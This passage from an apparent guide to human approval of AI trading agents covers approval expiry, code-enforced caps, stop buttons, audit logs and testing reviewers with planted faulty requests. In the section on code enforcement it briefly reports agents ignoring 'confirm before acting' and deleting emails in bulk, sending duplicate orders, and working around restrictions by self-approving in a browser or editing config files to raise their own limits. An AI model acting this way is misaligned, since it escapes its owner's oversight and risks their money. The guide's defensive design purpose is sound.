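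Each approval should also work only once. MangoApps' *AI Operations FAQ*, which describes AI agents for workplace software, says that an approved action runs immediately and that users can retry a failed one up to three times. Retrying a trade could buy the same contracts twice, so the code should first check the original order's status on the exchange. Any further purchase needs a new approval.

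The approval lapses if the price moves by more than two cents in either direction. The maximum price already limits most of the risk from a rise, but a limit order can still fill after bad news has pushed the price down. A new clarification of the market's rules should also cancel the approval.

Thirty minutes is a reasonable time limit for reviewing a trade on a contract that settles in several weeks. If the reviewer often needs longer, the owner can extend the limit for slow markets, as long as the code rechecks the price and the rules before it sends the order.

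If nobody answers the approval request, the agent doesn't trade. In the running example, a missed purchase costs an expected $13.43, while a purchase based on misread rules can lose about $200. Treating silence as consent would also remove the protection when the reviewer is asleep or overwhelmed.

Sales need a different default, because waiting for approval can keep the agent in a position it has good reason to leave. The owner can approve sales in advance if they only reduce an existing position, stay above a minimum price and happen no more than once a day in each market. The daily limit stops the agent from repeatedly selling and buying back the same contracts.

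### What code has to enforce whoever approves

A limit that exists only in the prompt can fail without warning. Tech Policy Press' *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* reports that Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an email agent to "confirm before acting". Her inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting emails in bulk. The *AI Trading Agents Disclaimer* from CrossTrade, which sells trading tools, warns that an AI program may ignore an instruction to stop trading or to ask first, and may send the same order twice.

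Some agents have also worked around a restriction to finish a task instead of stopping, so the approval step has to be one the agent can't complete itself. An agent that can control the browser where its owner is logged in to the broker could click "confirm" itself. The safest arrangement is for the owner to approve trades on a phone that the agent can't control.

The trading limits and account keys should be on a separate machine from the agent or under a separate user account. Webull's local software reads both from a configuration file on the customer's computer. An agent that can edit files there might raise its own limit, or read the keys and send orders without going through the software.

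Five controls should apply even when a person has approved the order:

- **Account permissions.** The agent gets a dedicated account with a fixed amount of money and no power to withdraw it. Robinhood restricts trading in this way, but an outside agent can still read the balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.
- **Caps.** The $200, $500 and $3,000 limits suggested earlier apply to approved orders too, so a tired reviewer can't accept a $2,000 mistake.
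- **A loss halt.** The 15% halt suggested earlier blocks approved purchases too.
- **A stop button.** It blocks new orders, cancels the unfilled ones and withdraws the agent's access. A button that only pauses the model could leave a standing bid on the exchange.
- **A log.** It records each request exactly as the reviewer saw it, the decision, the time taken and what the exchange did. The agent can add to the log but can't edit it.

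The owner should test the stop button during a quiet week by pressing it while a small bid is open, then checking with the exchange that the bid was cancelled.

### Testing the reviewer

The owner can measure how well approval works by planting faulty requests among the real ones. A planted request might reverse the side, use the wrong deadline, quote an old price or leave out a clause in the market's rules that excludes the expected event. Code marks these requests in a way the reviewer can't see, and blocks the trades even if the reviewer approves them.

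A private user who reviews their own agent's trades can have software insert the faults, so that they don't know which requests are faulty. They can start with a practice session of 60 saved requests, 20 of them faulty. The result will probably be too good, because people look harder when they expect a test. Planting one faulty request for every ten or twenty real ones after that gives a better picture of ordinary attention, but it takes months to collect enough results for a useful estimate.

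Even 20 planted requests can reveal a serious problem. If the reviewer catches three, their true catch rate is probably between 3% and 38%, which is below the 46% that the break-even calculation requires for $200 orders. If they catch ten, the plausible range is 27% to 73%, which includes 46%, so the test can't show whether review is worth its cost. A reviewer who refuses every request will catch every fault, so the owner should also count how many sound requests the reviewer refused.

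The software should time each decision. Reading 300 words of rules takes over a minute, so a reviewer who approves after ten seconds hasn't read them. A reviewer who takes a long time hasn't necessarily read them carefully, since they may have just left the screen open. If decision times fall steadily, that is a good reason to send fewer requests.

The owner should also follow refused trades until they settle and calculate what each would have earned at the prices available when it was refused. This takes a long time to show whether the refusals saved money, because the result of one order like the running example typically varies by about $150 either way. After 40 refusals, the average is still uncertain by about $47 per order, and it would take roughly 490 to reduce that to the $13.43 the agent expected to earn. The price a day after each refusal gives an earlier clue. If the contracts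 had usually become cheaper by then, the reviewer was probably right to refuse them.

An owner with a busy agent could run the missing experiment on whether approval increases profits. Code would randomly choose which orders below the threshold need approval, then compare the two groups' profits after subtracting the cost of delays and the reviewer's time. This would also need hundreds of trades, and the owner should exclude orders with a warning sign.

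### When to loosen or tighten approval

An agent can earn more freedom in stages:

1. It records forecasts without trading until several hundred have settled.
2. It trades with at most $50 per order, and a person approves every order.
3. After 50 reviewed orders in one type of market without a serious error, it gets standing approval there for small orders. A person still approves the larger ones.
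4. The owner reads the log every 30 days and renews the standing approval. If they don't renew it, it ends.

A serious error is buying or selling the wrong side, misreading the rules, duplicating an order or trying to exceed a limit, whether or not the trade made money. Profit is too noisy to use as the measure. After 50 orders without a serious error, the true error rate could still be up to about 6%, and after 100 it could be up to about 3%. These figures assume that the reviewer would have noticed any errors, so the owner should test the reviewer before relying on the figures.

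At $4 each, 50 reviews cost $200, which is a lot for an agent whose expected profit may be only a few dollars per order. Doing 50 reviews for each of ten market types would cost $2,000, so it makes more sense for an owner to start with one or two types.

A human should go back to approving every order when the developer changes the model, the exchange changes its rules or the agent enters a new type of market, and also after a loss halt or a serious error. MangoApps' software pauses its agents when their error rate passes a threshold, but only after at least five actions, so that a single failure doesn't stop them. That is sensible for routine office tasks, but in trading, one purchase on the wrong side is enough reason to pause, because it probably came from a fault that will affect the next order too.

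If the reviewer misses too many planted faults, more approval requests will make matters worse. The owner should send fewer requests, lower the caps or find another reviewer.

### One policy applied to five orders

The following orders are for Kalshi contracts. The agent has a clean record of more than 50 reviewed orders in the relevant type of market. Costs are calculated at current offer prices and include the taker fee.

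| Order | Cost | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example: 320 YES at up to $0.62, forecast 0.66 | $198 | The stake on the event is above $150 | A person decides within 30 minutes |
| 50 YES at $0.40, forecast 0.45, three days to settlement | $21 | Small stake, no warning sign | The agent buys under standing approval |
| 500 NO at $0.35, forecast of 82% for NO | $183 | The forecast is 47 points from the price | Held until a person explains the gap |
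| 100 YES at $0.50 and 100 NO at $0.44 on the same question, a gap likely to last seconds | $97 | No standing rule covers two-part trades | Skipped, giving up a profit of about $2.50 |
| 40 YES at $0.70 on the owner's employer, forecast 0.95 | $29 | The employer is on the block list | Code refuses, and nobody can approve it |

The fourth order might be a good trade, and an owner who wants such trades could write a standing rule for them. The rule would have to specify what happens if only one of the two parts fills.

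In the running example, suppose the reviewer opens the request after 20 minutes and YES now costs $0.63. The approval has already lapsed because the price has moved by three cents. The agent can look for the cause and prepare a new request, but it can't raise the maximum price just to complete the purchase.
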